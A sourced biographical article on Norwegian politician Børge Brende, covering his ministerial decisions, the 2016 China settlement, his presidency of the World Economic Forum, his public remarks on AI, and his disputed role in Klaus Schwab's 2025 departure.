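# Børge Brende: from Norwegian minister to President of the World Economic Forum

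## What did Brende do in Norwegian politics before he led the Forum?

Børge Brende (born 25 September 1965) is a Norwegian Conservative politician who headed three ministries between 2001 and 2017 and then ran the World Economic Forum until February 2026. According to the Norwegian news site NewsInEnglish.no, the Forum is an independent non-profit foundation in Geneva, dating from 1971, that promotes cooperation between governments and business. Klaus Schwab founded it, and company fees pay for most of its work. It is best known for its annual meeting at Davos. Its highest authority is a Board of Trustees drawn from business, politics and international institutions, which Schwab chaired until April 2025. As president, Brende managed the organisation from day to day.

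Brende grew up in Trondheim and led the Young Conservatives, the Conservative Party's youth wing, from 1988 to 1990. He sat on Trondheim city council from 1991 to 1997 and was first deputy leader of the national party from 1994 to 1998. In 1997 he entered the Storting, Norway's parliament, as a member for Sør-Trøndelag, the county around Trondheim. Biographies disagree about when he left. Global Outlook's *Børge Brende* gives 2009, when his third term ended, while Energy Alliance's speaker profile, *Børge Brende*, gives 2007, probably because he took a job at the Forum a few weeks into 2008.

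### The environment ministry and the carbon dioxide permit

Prime Minister Kjell Magne Bondevik made Brende environment minister in October 2001. Brende pressed the British government to stop the Sellafield reprocessing plant from releasing technetium-99, a radioactive waste product, into the sea. He also chaired the UN Commission on Sustainable Development in 2003 and 2004, when it focused on water, sanitation and housing. The government enlarged Rondane National Park and created new parks, including Dovre. The Energy Alliance's speaker biography credits Brende with expanding Norway's national park area by more than half, but the parks were part of a national plan that the Storting had already approved, so he deserves at most part of the credit.

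The best-documented decision of his time there concerned a proposal to release 5.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide into the sea. At the Kyoto climate summit in December 1997, Japan, the United States and Norway had agreed to study whether the deep ocean could store CO2 captured from power stations. The researchers first planned a test off Hawaii and then turned to Norway. On 18 January 2002 the Norwegian Institute for Water Research (NIVA) applied to make ten releases of liquid CO2, each of at most 540 kilograms, from the seabed at a depth of 800 metres. *The international project on CO2 ocean sequestration* (Golmen, 2002) reprints the official letters in translation, so readers can follow the case step by step, though Golmen managed the project and had a stake in the outcome.

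The Norwegian Pollution Control Authority replied within a week that the release needed no permit. On 31 May Ingvild Vaggen Malvik, a Socialist Left member of the Storting, asked Brende whether he stood behind that decision. She objected that there had been no public hearing and, mistakenly, that American authorities had turned the experiment down. The US regulator was still reviewing the application, and the sponsors withdrew it in July, according to the EPA's *Applicant Withdraws Request for Carbon Dioxide Research Permit* (2002).

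Brende answered on 7 June. Norwegian law lets a polluter go ahead without a permit only if the release will not cause "serious harm or inconvenience", and he told the Storting that experts could not rule this out, even though the amounts were small. He therefore had the authority start again and treat the matter as a permit application, with a hearing. About ten bodies replied, including fishermen's associations and the Institute of Marine Research, and only the environmental groups objected.

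On 5 July the authority granted the permit, reasoning that the release was small, would last about ten days and was not likely to do significant damage. It also concluded that the experiment was not "dumping" under either of the treaties that restrict waste disposal at sea, the global London Convention of 1972 and the OSPAR Convention of 1992, which covers the north-east Atlantic. WWF-Norway and Greenpeace Nordic appealed to the ministry that month. Both accepted that the test itself would have little direct effect, but they objected that it might lead to large-scale disposal, with unpredictable effects on marine life, gas leaking back into the air and, as they read the treaties, a breach of both. In *Norway must not permit ocean dumping of CO2* (2002), Greenpeace had already called the plan illegal dumping of industrial waste. NIVA replied that the gas was pure CO2 made for the food industry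 and therefore not waste. The authority found nothing new in the appeals and stood by its permit.

Brende's ministry revoked the permit on 22 August. It conceded that pollution alone was not grounds for refusal, but gave "decisive weight" to the unsettled legal question of whether any future storage of CO2 in the ocean would be compatible with the sea treaties. The OSPAR countries had taken up that question in June and asked their legal experts for an opinion, due a year later. The ministry wanted the answer before anyone experimented. It added that nobody yet knew whether ocean storage would count as a climate measure under the Kyoto Protocol, and that this test would reveal little about leakage to the atmosphere.

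So the ministry stopped the experiment, which all sides thought nearly harmless, because of doubts about the legality of something much larger that might follow it. NIVA objected to this reasoning in an October memo to the ministry, asking whether the government would now block other research whose results somebody might one day use unlawfully. It also complained that the ministry had helped to launch the project in 1997 and was now letting the institute take the blame. NIVA put its direct loss at 200,000 kroner, and the project had to cancel ship charters worth $640,000. Other scientists blamed pressure groups for Brende's decision in a journal letter covered in edie's *Scientists express dismay at cancellation of CO2 sequestration project*. More than two decades later, Haugan and Golmen (2025), in *The International ‘CTI’ Project on CO2 ocean sequestration*, recalled Brende arguing that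 approval would have signalled an intention to allow the method on a large scale. The written ruling is narrower and rests on the unfinished treaty review.

### Trade minister, Red Cross and two spells in Geneva

In June 2004 Brende moved to the Ministry of Trade and Industry, where he ran a programme to cut red tape for business and where new seed-capital funds were approved. His biographers say that funding for innovation rose by 30% by the end of his term. The ministry's draft budget for 2006 proposed raising one category of research funding by 131 million kroner, to about 480 million. The Bondevik government lost the election of September 2005, and Brende left office that October. In opposition he was the Conservatives' lead negotiator in the talks that produced a cross-party climate agreement in 2008.

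He worked for the Forum twice before he led it. The Nordic Page's *Brende is to Be New Foreign Minister of Norway* (2013) dates his first spell there from January 2008, as a managing director in charge of relations with governments and civil society. In 2009 he left to become secretary general of the Norwegian Red Cross, which sent a field hospital to Haiti after the earthquake of January 2010. He returned to the Forum in 2011, again as a managing director, and stayed until he became foreign minister in October 2013. He had also served since 2005 as international vice-chairman of a body that advises the Chinese government, the China Council for International Cooperation on Environment and Development.

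### Foreign minister: the settlement with China

Prime Minister Erna Solberg gave Brende the foreign ministry partly because of those contacts. Relations with China had been frozen since October 2010, when the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, a dissident serving an 11-year prison sentence for "inciting subversion of state power". The Storting appoints the committee and the government has no say in its choices, but China held the government responsible, cut off political contact and let talks on a free trade agreement lapse. Labour's foreign ministers Jonas Gahr Støre and Espen Barth Eide both tried to repair relations and failed. According to a 2023 NewsInEnglish.no article, Jens Stoltenberg, who was prime minister at the time of the award, later said he had refused China's terms and still thought that was the right decision.

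Brende made repairing relations with China his priority, and this soon involved concessions. In April 2014, when the Dalai Lama was about to visit Oslo, Brende said that if the government met him "it could become difficult to normalize our relationship with China", as Isaac Stone Fish recalled in a ChinaFile discussion (2016). The government did not meet him. After a long series of confidential talks, Brende flew unannounced to Beijing, where he and the Chinese side announced on 19 December 2016 that relations were normal again.

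The two governments issued a joint statement of four points, printed in Xinhua's *Full Text* (2016). In the third, Norway:

- declared that it "fully respects China's development path and social system";
- repeated its commitment to the one-China policy, under which it does not recognise Taiwan as a separate state;
- attached "high importance to China's core interests and major concerns" and promised not to support actions that undermine them;
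- undertook to do its best to avoid any future damage to relations.

China made no matching commitments about Norway's political system or interests. The text does not mention human rights, and it does not include an apology, which China had demanded and Norway had repeatedly refused, according to The Local's *Norway and China to normalize relationship after Nobel rift* (2016). Solberg told reporters that Norway had made no concessions, but Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said Norway had "reflected profoundly" on the causes of the rift, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Holds Talks with Foreign Minister Borge Brende of Norway* (2016).

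In the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Full normalisation of relations with China* (2016), Brende listed Norway's gains as political contact after six years without it, an immediate return to the trade talks, and prospects for cooperation on climate and the Arctic. He had also asked for Norwegian exports to receive normal treatment again. Salmon producers had suffered most visibly, and their shares rose on the day of the announcement. The wider economic damage is less clear. Solberg said Norway had missed the growth that other countries enjoyed in China, but Marc Lanteigne pointed out in the ChinaFile discussion that trade between the two countries had grown steadily throughout the freeze. The two governments had still not concluded a free trade agreement in 2023.

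Støre, by then leader of the opposition, praised the settlement in the Storting, but many others criticized it. The heads of the writers' association PEN and of Amnesty in Norway objected that it left out human rights, the Taiwan Sentinel reported. Human Rights Watch's *Which Norway Will Visit China* (2017) called it "absurd and deeply troubling" for a democracy to repeat an authoritarian government's line. The scholar Robert Barnett, writing on ChinaFile, thought the statement worse in principle than those France and Denmark had made in 2009 after their leaders met the Dalai Lama, because those governments were at least answering for their own actions.

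Andersen (2017), in *Brende, Kina og en skiftende verdensorden*, raised a milder objection to the wording. Chinese officials routinely use the terms sovereignty, territorial integrity and core interests to defend their claims in the South China Sea, and all three appear in the Norwegian text. Norway may therefore have lent some support to claims that conflict with the freedom of navigation it depends on as a shipping nation. Andersen granted that the settlement was a diplomatic success and that Norway's room for manoeuvre had perhaps not shrunk much, but he suspected that China's had grown.

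Brende dismissed the complaints about wording, telling the newspaper Aftenposten that the statement used perfectly ordinary UN diplomatic language. In March 2017 he wrote that it did not restrict Norway's freedom of action. He also argued that a rules-based world order under strain could not do without China, which had lately defended free trade and the Paris climate agreement. The Norwegian scholar Øystein Tunsjø defended him more fully on ChinaFile. Tunsjø wrote that any country that establishes relations with China accepts much the same principles, that the Danish and French texts had gone further, and that the critics had offered no other way out of the deadlock. The Danish note, however, was about Tibet. Norway's promise is vaguer, and Andersen thought that this would let China invoke it in more situations.

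The promise was first seriously tested months later, in the summer of 2017, when doctors found that Liu, still a prisoner, was terminally ill. The United States and the EU called on China to let him go abroad for treatment. Solberg declined to join them, saying that cooperation with China was "still fragile" and that the foreign ministry's spokesman would handle the matter. Brende avoided every question about it, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *Ministers carefully respond to critics*. Liu died that year. In an article quoted by NewsInEnglish.no, Petter Eide of the Socialist Left party accused Solberg and Brende of letting China dictate what they could say.

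Brende replied to this sort of charge that Norway now had a channel. In August 2017 the two countries held political consultations with human rights on the agenda, and in comments published by the Norwegian government he welcomed a forum for discussing "all issues of relevance to our interests". Later research partly supports him. In *European countries differ in how they talk critical issues with China*, Hans Jørgen Gåsemyr of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI) found Norway "quite active" on human rights in China by European standards, though not especially tough. But Solberg herself gave the new relationship as her reason for staying silent over Liu, which counts against the claim that the statement changed nothing.

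It is unclear how much of the settlement was Brende's own work. Andersen gives the ministry's diplomats a large share of the credit and thinks China also had growing reasons to settle. One reason, the China scholar Harald Bøckman suggested in NewsInEnglish.no's *‘Uphill battle’ with China finally won*, was that Beijing wanted to resolve its smaller disputes before Donald Trump took office.

### Colombia, Gaza and the Arctic

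The Colombian peace process was well under way when Brende became foreign minister. Juan Manuel Santos, elected president in 2010, had begun secret talks with FARC, the country's largest guerrilla group, with Norway and Cuba as facilitators. The talks became public in 2012, while Labour still governed in Oslo. De Carvalho and Andersen (2017) write in *Engasjementspolitikk på autopilot* that the Norwegian team on the ground did the main work, together with the ministry, the embassies and outside partners. A foreign minister could add political authority at difficult moments. Brende travelled to Cuba and Colombia several times, followed the negotiations closely and represented Norway in Havana when the parties signed a ceasefire on 23 June 2016. A peace agreement followed later that year.

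That contribution was real, but smaller than the "central role" some accounts give him. De Carvalho and Andersen noticed that he himself hardly mentioned Colombia in his reports to the Storting, which featured China most prominently. *Foreign policy address to the Storting 2017* (Brende, 2017) mentions progress towards peace in Colombia only briefly, in a list of good news.

In October 2014 Brende co-hosted a conference in Cairo on rebuilding Gaza, as chairman of the Ad Hoc Liaison Committee, the group of donors that coordinates aid to the Palestinians. Participants pledged $5.4 billion. In July 2015 Norway, Canada, Denmark (on behalf of Greenland), Russia and the United States declared that they would keep their vessels from commercial fishing in the international waters of the central Arctic Ocean. Brende was the responsible minister in Norway, but his personal part in the joint declaration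 is hard to determine.

### How researchers judged him, and his answer

Brende left office on 20 October 2017, after a little over four years. Only four foreign ministers since 1973 had served longer, according to Leira and Græger (2017). Their article, *Diplomatiminister Brende*, introduced a set of assessments in the journal Internasjonal Politikk, most of them unflattering. Leira and Græger saw a reactive "diplomacy minister", absorbed in personal relations and concrete cases. De Carvalho and Andersen thought that Norway's peace work had run on autopilot, although they counted sending troops and a transport aircraft to the UN force in Mali as a success.

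The harshest assessment came from Neumann (2017), in *Utenriksminister Børge Brende (2013-2017)*, who called Brende's performance the weakest since Jan Petersen's in 2001–2005. Neumann ranked widening a country's room for manoeuvre highest, followed by new initiatives and then the upkeep of existing business, and he found little from Brende above the lowest level. He also accused Brende of micromanaging his staff and blaming them when he got stuck. On China, he argued that professing respect for its social system broke with 70 years of Norwegian distance from authoritarian regimes. Brende's low rating depends partly on Neumann's scale, which ranks problem-solving last, so he scores poorly even though he ended the particular dispute his prime minister had hired him to end.

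His constant travelling drew criticism too. Andersen cites 251 days away in his first year and a half, but did not find that excessive, since Brende was also responsible for development aid. (The recipients of ministry grants in those years included the Forum and the International Peace Institute, a New York think tank.)

Brende, by then back in Geneva as the Forum's president, rejected the assessments. In NewsInEnglish.no's *Ex-foreign minister defends his record*, he complained of unsubstantiated opinions and of bias by Græger and Neumann, and said the researchers had not looked at his work as a whole. He pointed to China and Colombia, to Norway's help with the nuclear agreement with Iran and the removal of chemical weapons from Syria, and to the return of Joshua French, a Norwegian imprisoned in Congo. He had also been in office during Russia's annexation of Crimea, the war in Syria and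 the refugee crisis of 2015. "I think we ran things securely and predictably in an extremely demanding situation," he said.

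## What did Brende do as president, and what did he say about AI?

### The post under Schwab

On 15 September 2017 Klaus Schwab announced that the Board of Trustees had nominated Brende to the "new role of President", according to International Finance's *Norway’s Foreign Minister joins World Economic Forum*. The Local's *Norway FM Brende named new World Economic Forum president* quotes Brende telling reporters in Oslo that the world needed an organisation "that is impartial and can build trust". The Forum formally welcomed him on 23 October.

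As president, Brende chaired the Managing Board, which carried out the Forum's strategy. Schwab stayed on as full-time executive chairman and was responsible for the strategy itself. In an interview printed in the World Economic Forum's *Welcoming return for Børge Brende!* (2017), Schwab gave two reasons for the split. Fifteen people reported directly to him, which broke the management rules he had taught students for more than 30 years, and the Forum's statutes called for a separate president with operational responsibility. He expected Brende to coordinate the Forum's activities better and strengthen its relations with governments. Asked when he would hand over to a successor, Schwab said "Certainly not soon." The Forum then had about 700 employees and an annual budget of 300 million Swiss francs. It added the title of chief executive to Brende's post in 2024.

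Since Schwab controlled strategy for most of this period, a Forum policy was not necessarily Brende's own idea, even when he signed it.

### The agreement with the United Nations

Brende and Amina Mohammed, the UN's deputy secretary-general, signed one such policy, *The United Nations-World Economic Forum Strategic Partnership Framework for the 2030 Agenda*, in New York on 13 June 2019. Although the World Economic Forum (2019) announced the partnership as the result of a meeting between Schwab and UN Secretary-General António Guterres, Inter Press Service (2019) reported that the two men looked on during the signing.

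The two organisations wanted to speed up work on the UN's development goals for 2030. They chose six fields: finance, climate change, health, digital cooperation, gender equality, and education and skills. Digital cooperation included work on "standards for digital governance", and the education plans included bringing AI into teaching. The Forum would invite the secretary-general to give a keynote speech at its Davos meetings and other UN leaders to its regional ones. Both sides would publicise the joint work, and their leaders would review progress once a year. Neither side took on legal obligations, and each would pay its own costs.

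Even so, more than 200 civil society groups came out against the agreement in September 2019, according to Common Dreams (2019). More than 400 organisations eventually signed a letter, published by the Transnational Institute, that asked Guterres to end the partnership. They called it "corporate capture" and predicted that company leaders would become "whisper advisors" to the heads of UN departments. They also pointed to an older Forum report, the *Global Redesign Initiative*, which had proposed that agreements between governments be only one component of global cooperation, and sometimes not the most important.

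Harris Gleckman made a more detailed case in openDemocracy's *How the United Nations is quietly being turned into a public-private partnership*. He objected that Guterres had not put the draft to the UN's member states, that multinationals now had a place in the UN that no academic, religious or youth body had, and that the text trimmed the development goals to suit business. His last point is only partly right, because he wrote that the finance section called only for a shared understanding of sustainable investing, when it also calls for more investment in renewable energy and wider access to digital finance. It omits tax avoidance, as he said. His complaint about procedure is harder to answer, because the UN gives each country one vote but had made this arrangement without a vote.

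Stephen Browne, who worked in the UN development system for more than 30 years, told Inter Press Service that the UN entered partnerships "as if they are a desirable end in themselves", without first working out what people would gain from them.

Guterres defended the agreement as "rooted in UN norms and values" and called the private sector's role invaluable. In *How to Find Order in a Chaotic New World*, a New York Times article from early 2025, Brende wrote that large institutions such as the UN should help set agendas, while smaller networks of companies and countries "should increasingly help deliver results". He wanted corporations to take part "when it makes sense". This would leave the UN a say in the aims but give companies much of the role in carrying them out that the letter's signatories had feared. The dispute gained a new element in 2026, when the US Justice Department released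 messages about the Forum and the UN that Brende had exchanged with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

### The "Group of Three"

In August 2023, at a business summit in New Delhi, Brende predicted that the United States, China and India would lead the new world order and called them a "G3". According to Mishra (2023), in *'India, US and China will lead the New World Order'*, Brende's reasons were that India was the fastest-growing major economy for the third year running, had a young population, and had connected most of its people through digital identity cards. He expected India to become the world's third-largest economy. In Mishra's account, Brende was forecasting which countries would hold power and did not propose a new body or rules for the three to follow. Brende also urged governments not to cut their economies off from one another.

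The forecast left out Europe, but by November 2025 he was talking of a "G4" that included it, followed by fast-growing economies such as Indonesia, Malaysia, Nigeria and Brazil. He now expected more trade deals among groups of countries and fewer worldwide ones. He called this looser arrangement "disordered cooperation". Rivals would compete in some areas and work together in others, such as pandemics and cybercrime, much as the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War.

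### His statements on AI

Brende wrote little about AI. The articles of his that the World Economic Forum lists from about 2023 to 2025 are mostly about trade, climate and cooperation, and none is mainly about AI. He gave his views on AI in interviews and at conferences, where he usually discussed it as a question of economic growth and of power between states.

At the 2023 New Delhi summit, Brende was optimistic about jobs, saying that new technology would create more sophisticated work and bring prosperity, provided people could retrain. He called for countries to agree on common guidelines. He also compared AI regulation to traffic rules, as he would again later, and said that a city without such rules falls into chaos.

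Brende made his strongest call for control of AI at the Doha Forum in December 2024, in a session on the geopolitics of AI. "I think we need an agreement on the algorithm above the algorithms", he said, and suggested that one algorithm might check that the others "do work in the interest of humankind". He also thought it was a good idea that "humans are on top of the algorithms". These quotations come from The Sociable's *WEF president calls for an algorithm to control other algorithms* (2024). He did not explain how such an algorithm would work, who would run it or what would happen if it failed. He was discussing the rivalry between the United States and China, and said both believed that the winner in AI would be the most powerful nation. He hoped that self-interest would lead them to agree on "some traffic rules".

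The two main reports of that session differ on who gave two of the figures. According to The Sociable, Brende said that only 20% of Africans have internet access and that cybercrime could cost $10 trillion a year by 2025. The Peninsula's *Experts at Doha Forum call for turning AI into tool* (2024) attributes the first figure to Deemah Al Yahya of the Digital Cooperation Organization and the second to Jared Cohen of Goldman Sachs. In both reports, Brende was worried about poor countries that lack the electricity and internet connections to use AI.

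In January 2025 Brende told TIME's Sam Jacobs that AI might narrow the gap between strong and weak or might turn out "winner-takes-all", and he again asked for "basic traffic rules". In his New York Times article that winter, he wrote that generative AI, which produces text and images, promised economic gains but was "fast becoming a front line of misinformation and competition among nations".

His most widely reported comments on AI came in early November 2025. In Berlin he said that investors had put $500 billion into AI that year and that bubbles might be developing in AI and cryptocurrency, according to Michael West Media's *World Economic Forum head warns of AI, crypto bubbles* (2025). He still expected new technologies to drive growth and thought they might raise productivity by 10% over the coming decade, which is slightly less than 1% a year. He had given the same figure for generative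 AI in Doha. He added that the benefits would have to "trickle down".

On 5 November, he extended the warning, telling reporters in São Paulo that "we could possibly see bubbles moving forward" and listing "a crypto bubble", "an AI bubble" and "a debt bubble". He said governments had not been so deeply in debt since 1945. Griffin (2025), in *World Economic Forum chief warns of three possible 'bubbles' in global economy*, noted that technology shares were falling sharply at the time.

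He had also become less optimistic about jobs. He said that in the worst case, AI could create a new "Rust Belt" in big cities with many back-office workers, and he mentioned recent job cuts at Amazon and Nestlé. The original Rust Belt is the part of the United States that lost its heavy industry. He still argued that productivity was "the only way over time to increase prosperity" and would allow employers to pay better salaries.

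Shortly before Davos in January 2026, Brende credited the "huge investments in artificial intelligence" with keeping the world economy resilient. He also cited scientists who think AI could compress two decades of research into two or three years, according to Asianet Newsable's *WEF CEO touts AI resilience, warns of global debt before Davos meet* (2026). Business Today's *From War To Debt, Brende Outlines Risks Shaping A Fragile World Order* (2026) reports that days later he again included a possible AI bubble among the main risks to stability. If AI spending is holding up the economy, as Brende suggested, a collapse in that spending would hurt much more of the economy than the technology companies.

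NDTV's *AI Can Transform Humanity, But Misuse Is the Real Threat* paraphrases him as also warning about misuse, "from disinformation to lethal weapons". No statement by him is known on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), on humans losing control of advanced AI, or on AI as a threat to human survival. His Doha remarks come closest to these subjects. In Berlin he mentioned "superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people), but only in a list of technologies in which a country might seek to lead.

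### What the Forum did on AI

The Forum's work on AI began before Brende became president. Schwab said in his 2017 interview that officials and companies were already developing principles for AI, drones and other new technologies at a campus in San Francisco. A later programme, the Global AI Action Alliance, started with more than 100 organisations. Its steering committee included the head of IBM, the OECD, UNESCO and the leader of the International Trade Union Confederation, according to VentureBeat.

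On 15 June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT appeared, the World Economic Forum (2023) launched the AI Governance Alliance to produce recommendations on generative AI. The alliance's three areas of work were safe systems, sustainable uses, and "resilient governance and regulation". Managing director Jeremy Jurgens, not Brende, spoke for the Forum in the announcement. That November the Forum held an AI Governance Summit for more than 200 people, according to Brookings.

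The alliance later published reports on regulating generative AI and on evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It is now called the AI Global Alliance and has more than 600 members from over 500 organisations. The World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* states that its purpose is to drive "the global adoption of AI" that is transparent and accountable. Since early 2025, its reports have covered national competitiveness, energy use and how companies can get results from AI, as well as governance. So the Forum now promotes the technology as well as advising on its rules.

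AI also became more prominent in the Forum's Global Risks Reports, which draw on a survey of people in business, government and other fields. The 2023 edition ranked the cost of living as the top short-term risk, IT-Online reported. The 2024 edition warned that false information powered by AI could erode democracy and polarise societies. Many of the 1,500 respondents were worried about elections due that year, according to GZERO Media's *WEF's worst global threats*. The rankings reflect the respondents' fears, and Brende's own views may have differed.

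At Davos in 2024, participants talked mainly about misinformation, lost jobs and the gap between rich and poor countries, and less about AI ending humanity, IOL reported. Two years later, with Brende as president of the World Economic Forum, which hosted the debate, the heads of leading AI companies openly discussed how to control AI. In a session transcribed by the Forum (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked how people could keep control of systems "smarter than any human". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind warned that a race between rival projects would make it much harder to build such systems safely.

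Gleckman's criticism of the UN agreement is also relevant to the AI alliance, though he wrote it four years earlier. He argued that such groups consist largely of multinationals that select themselves and the partners they want, with no common rules to protect everyone their decisions affect. The alliance's launch announcement included endorsements from executives of Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM, all companies that would have to follow AI rules, and none from a government or a civil society group. But the Forum invited regulators and civil society to join, and no government has to adopt what the alliance recommends.

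The World Economic Forum's *We must come together to ensure an AI future* (2023) called the efforts of the UN, the OECD, the G7 and national governments promising but insufficient, because generative AI was developing and spreading too fast for them to manage without companies. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, wanted powerful technologies developed openly, "not just behind-closed-doors in Silicon Valley", and said the alliance would bring new voices into the debate. These are good reasons for governments to consult the companies, but they do not settle who should decide when a rule would protect the public and cost the companies money.

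At Davos in January 2026, Larry Fink, the Forum's co-chair and head of the investment company BlackRock, conceded part of the wider criticism, saying the Forum had to regain public trust by widening participation and becoming more transparent, according to Digital Watch's *Welcoming Remarks and Special Address* (2026). Brende defended the Forum by saying that it brings governments, business and civil society together on contested questions and that their strong disagreements there are a good sign, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Closing Remarks* (2026).

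## What part did Brende play when Klaus Schwab left in 2025?

Schwab gave up the chair in April 2025, as the trustees opened an investigation into his conduct, which is why Larry Fink was co-chair at Davos in January 2026. Brende ran the Forum as chief executive before, during and after Schwab's exit. A Swiss business magazine has named Brende as one of three men who pushed Schwab out, but it offers little evidence.

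### The 2024 restructuring and the workplace inquiry

On 21 May 2024 Schwab told staff in a memo that he would step aside as executive chairman, which he described as part of a long-planned transition. He stayed on as non-executive chair of the Board of Trustees, and Brende, already president, also became chief executive. According to a Financial Times article republished by Swissinfo as *Downfall in Davos*, the Forum's rules from 2015, when Switzerland recognised it as an international organisation, envisaged separating the chair from executive management once Schwab retired. They also required at least one member of the Schwab family on the board.

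Shortly before the memo, Schwab had written to the publisher and the editor-in-chief of the Wall Street Journal with concerns about an article its reporters were preparing. The article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried, came out on 29 June. The reporters had interviewed more than 80 current and former Forum employees. They wrote that at least six women had lost their jobs or seen their careers suffer when they were pregnant or returning from maternity leave, and that about six others described sexual harassment by senior managers. Black employees described racial slurs and missed promotions. Three women said Schwab had made suggestive comments to them.

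The Forum replied that Schwab had never made sexual advances to an employee, that it investigated all complaints, and that many of the former staff had left because of poor performance or restructuring. In a separate statement, the World Economic Forum (2024) accused the Journal of publishing "demonstrably false assertions".

The article does not name Brende, but it describes a message sent to "the Forum's president", the post he then held. An employee who accused a manager of sexual harassment in 2018 wrote to the president and the head of human resources that the episode had left her afraid to go to work and that other women had similar stories. The Forum said it had investigated and dismissed the manager within a week. The article does not report what the president did.

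A committee of trustees hired two law firms, Covington & Burling of Washington and Homburger of Zurich, to investigate the allegations. Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, worked on the inquiry. The firms reported no breach of the law by the Forum and could not confirm the claims against Schwab. Brende emailed staff about the outcome. *Klaus Schwab stepping down as World Economic Forum chair after investigation*, a hostile article in The Blaze that draws on the Financial Times, quotes him as telling them that the committee had identified "leadership and management issues" that "do not meet our established standards". The leadership promised more training for managers.

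The inquiry cleared the Forum legally, but Brende acknowledged that its management had fallen short. He had been in charge of daily management since 2017, so some of those failings were presumably his. Schütz (2025), in *The Rebecca-Plot*, an article in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, writes that complaints procedures were primarily Brende's responsibility.

The trustees nevertheless asked Brende to reorganise the senior staff. According to Schütz, he pushed aside Jeremy Jurgens, who handled the contracts with large American companies, and Saadia Zahidi, a long-time confidante of Schwab. Schwab learned of the plan by email and protested to the board's vice-chairman, Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, that it would weaken the Forum. Brabeck rebuffed him, and the two fell out. Schütz calls the reorganisation a purge, but does not mention that the Journal had reported a 2018 bullying complaint against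 Jurgens. The Forum said the complaint was not actionable, and Jurgens did not comment. Brende may have been acting on the inquiry, weakening Schwab's circle, or both, and no published document shows which.

### Schwab's resignation

On 1 April 2025 Schwab told the trustees by email that he would "start the process of stepping down". The Forum said he would leave by January 2027. That date suited Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB) and a Forum trustee, whose term at the bank was due to end in 2027. Schütz writes that she had agreed to succeed Schwab in 2020, but then the French president, Emmanuel Macron, put her forward for the ECB. Schwab travelled to Frankfurt to see her again that April. They agreed on a timetable on 14 April, according to an extract from a book about the affair, Bilanz's *WEF* (2026).

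Two days later, the trustees received a nine-page email from a sender calling herself "Rebecca". The writers, who described themselves as current and former employees, threatened to publish their accusations unless Schwab resigned by 23 April. Fox News, citing the Journal, reported accusations that Schwab had asked junior staff to withdraw thousands of dollars from cash machines for him and had charged hotel massages to the Forum. Others concerned his wife Hilde's travel, royalties from books that Forum staff had helped to produce, and interference in the Forum's country rankings. Schwab denied all of them. He said he had repaid any private costs and had never collected a bonus of 5 million Swiss francs that the board agreed in 1999.

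Schütz gives the most detailed account of the next four days. On 17 April Thomas Buberl, head of the insurer AXA and of the board's audit and risk committee, told the trustees and Brende that his committee had hired Homburger to investigate. On 18 April Schwab wrote to Buberl demanding that he call off the investigation within 24 hours. Brabeck called an emergency board meeting the next morning. Schwab tried to postpone it, then gave up and sent Brabeck his resignation that evening. The trustees met without him on 20 April, Easter Sunday, approved the investigation and made Brabeck interim chair.

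The World Economic Forum (2025) announced the change on 21 April without mentioning the letter or the investigation. It quoted Schwab as saying that, following his announcement earlier that month, he had decided to step down "as I enter my 88th year".

Bloomberg's sources gave a different explanation in *WEF courts Lagarde as next leader after founder's abrupt exit*, republished by Swissinfo. They said Schwab threatened to quit if the investigation went ahead, then threatened legal action in an email to Buberl. The board did not back down, and he left. Schütz denies that Schwab threatened the trustees with legal action, saying that Schwab's criminal complaint was aimed only at the anonymous writers. By his account, most of the pressure was on Schwab. Buberl had apparently asked Schwab to resign at the end of March, and over the Easter weekend both Buberl and Brabeck threatened to resign if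 they did not get their way.

Schwab told Bloomberg that he and his wife rejected the allegations and that the trustees had "overreacted timewise" by ordering an investigation without first discussing it in depth.

Bloomberg and Schütz both rely largely on unnamed sources, and they disagree about who threatened whom. But both say that Schwab, then the chair, would not accept the investigation that the trustees insisted on continuing. His age may explain why he planned to retire by 2027, but it doesn't explain why he left over a weekend.

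### The claim that Brende helped to remove him

Brende appears only once in Schütz's account of those four days, as a recipient of Buberl's message. Yet according to one picture caption in the same article, Buberl, Brabeck and Brende "pushed for Schwabs removal from power", and according to another, all three took a "tough line" against him. Only Buberl and Brabeck are blamed in the introduction and main text.

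The text's claims about Brende are less serious. Employees noticed that he did little to defend Schwab after the first inquiry, though he told the Forum's sponsors that it had cleared Schwab. He also carried out the staff reorganisation. Schütz adds that with Schwab gone, Brende could at last step "out of the shadow of his father figure".

The most specific complaint is about Brende's planned seat on the governance committee, one of four committees that were to divide the board's work under the May 2024 changes. The Swiss authority that supervises foundations raised twelve reservations about the restructuring, and Schütz considers the one about Brende's seat particularly serious. A regulator would have reason to object, since Brende, as chief executive, would have helped to oversee his own management. Schwab heard about the plan only through unofficial channels and meant to raise it with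 Buberl that Easter Saturday. But Schütz does not say that Brende asked for the seat, and he writes that Brabeck and Buberl chose the committees' members.

None of this shows that Brende asked Schwab to leave, lobbied the trustees or helped the people who wrote the letter. He stood to gain some independence from Schwab, but that is only a possible motive.

Schütz's article also strongly favours Schwab. Schütz calls him "the great do-gooder" and the victim of a hate campaign, dismisses the accusations as petty before the investigators had reported, and wonders whether Moscow was behind them, but concedes that Schwab could be demanding and erratic with his staff. The two named sources who defend Schwab are Josef Ackermann, a former vice-chairman of the board, and Peter Nobel, a lawyer whom Schwab later hired. Many other details have no named source, and some, such as the coat Schwab left behind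 in his office, probably came from people close to him. Schütz quotes no reply from Brende, Buberl or Brabeck. The book extract that Bilanz published in October 2026 pictures Brende among the "key players", but it is not independent confirmation, because Schütz wrote that too.

Neither Brende nor the Forum is known to have answered this accusation. In May 2025 the Forum declined to discuss details of the investigation with Bloomberg.

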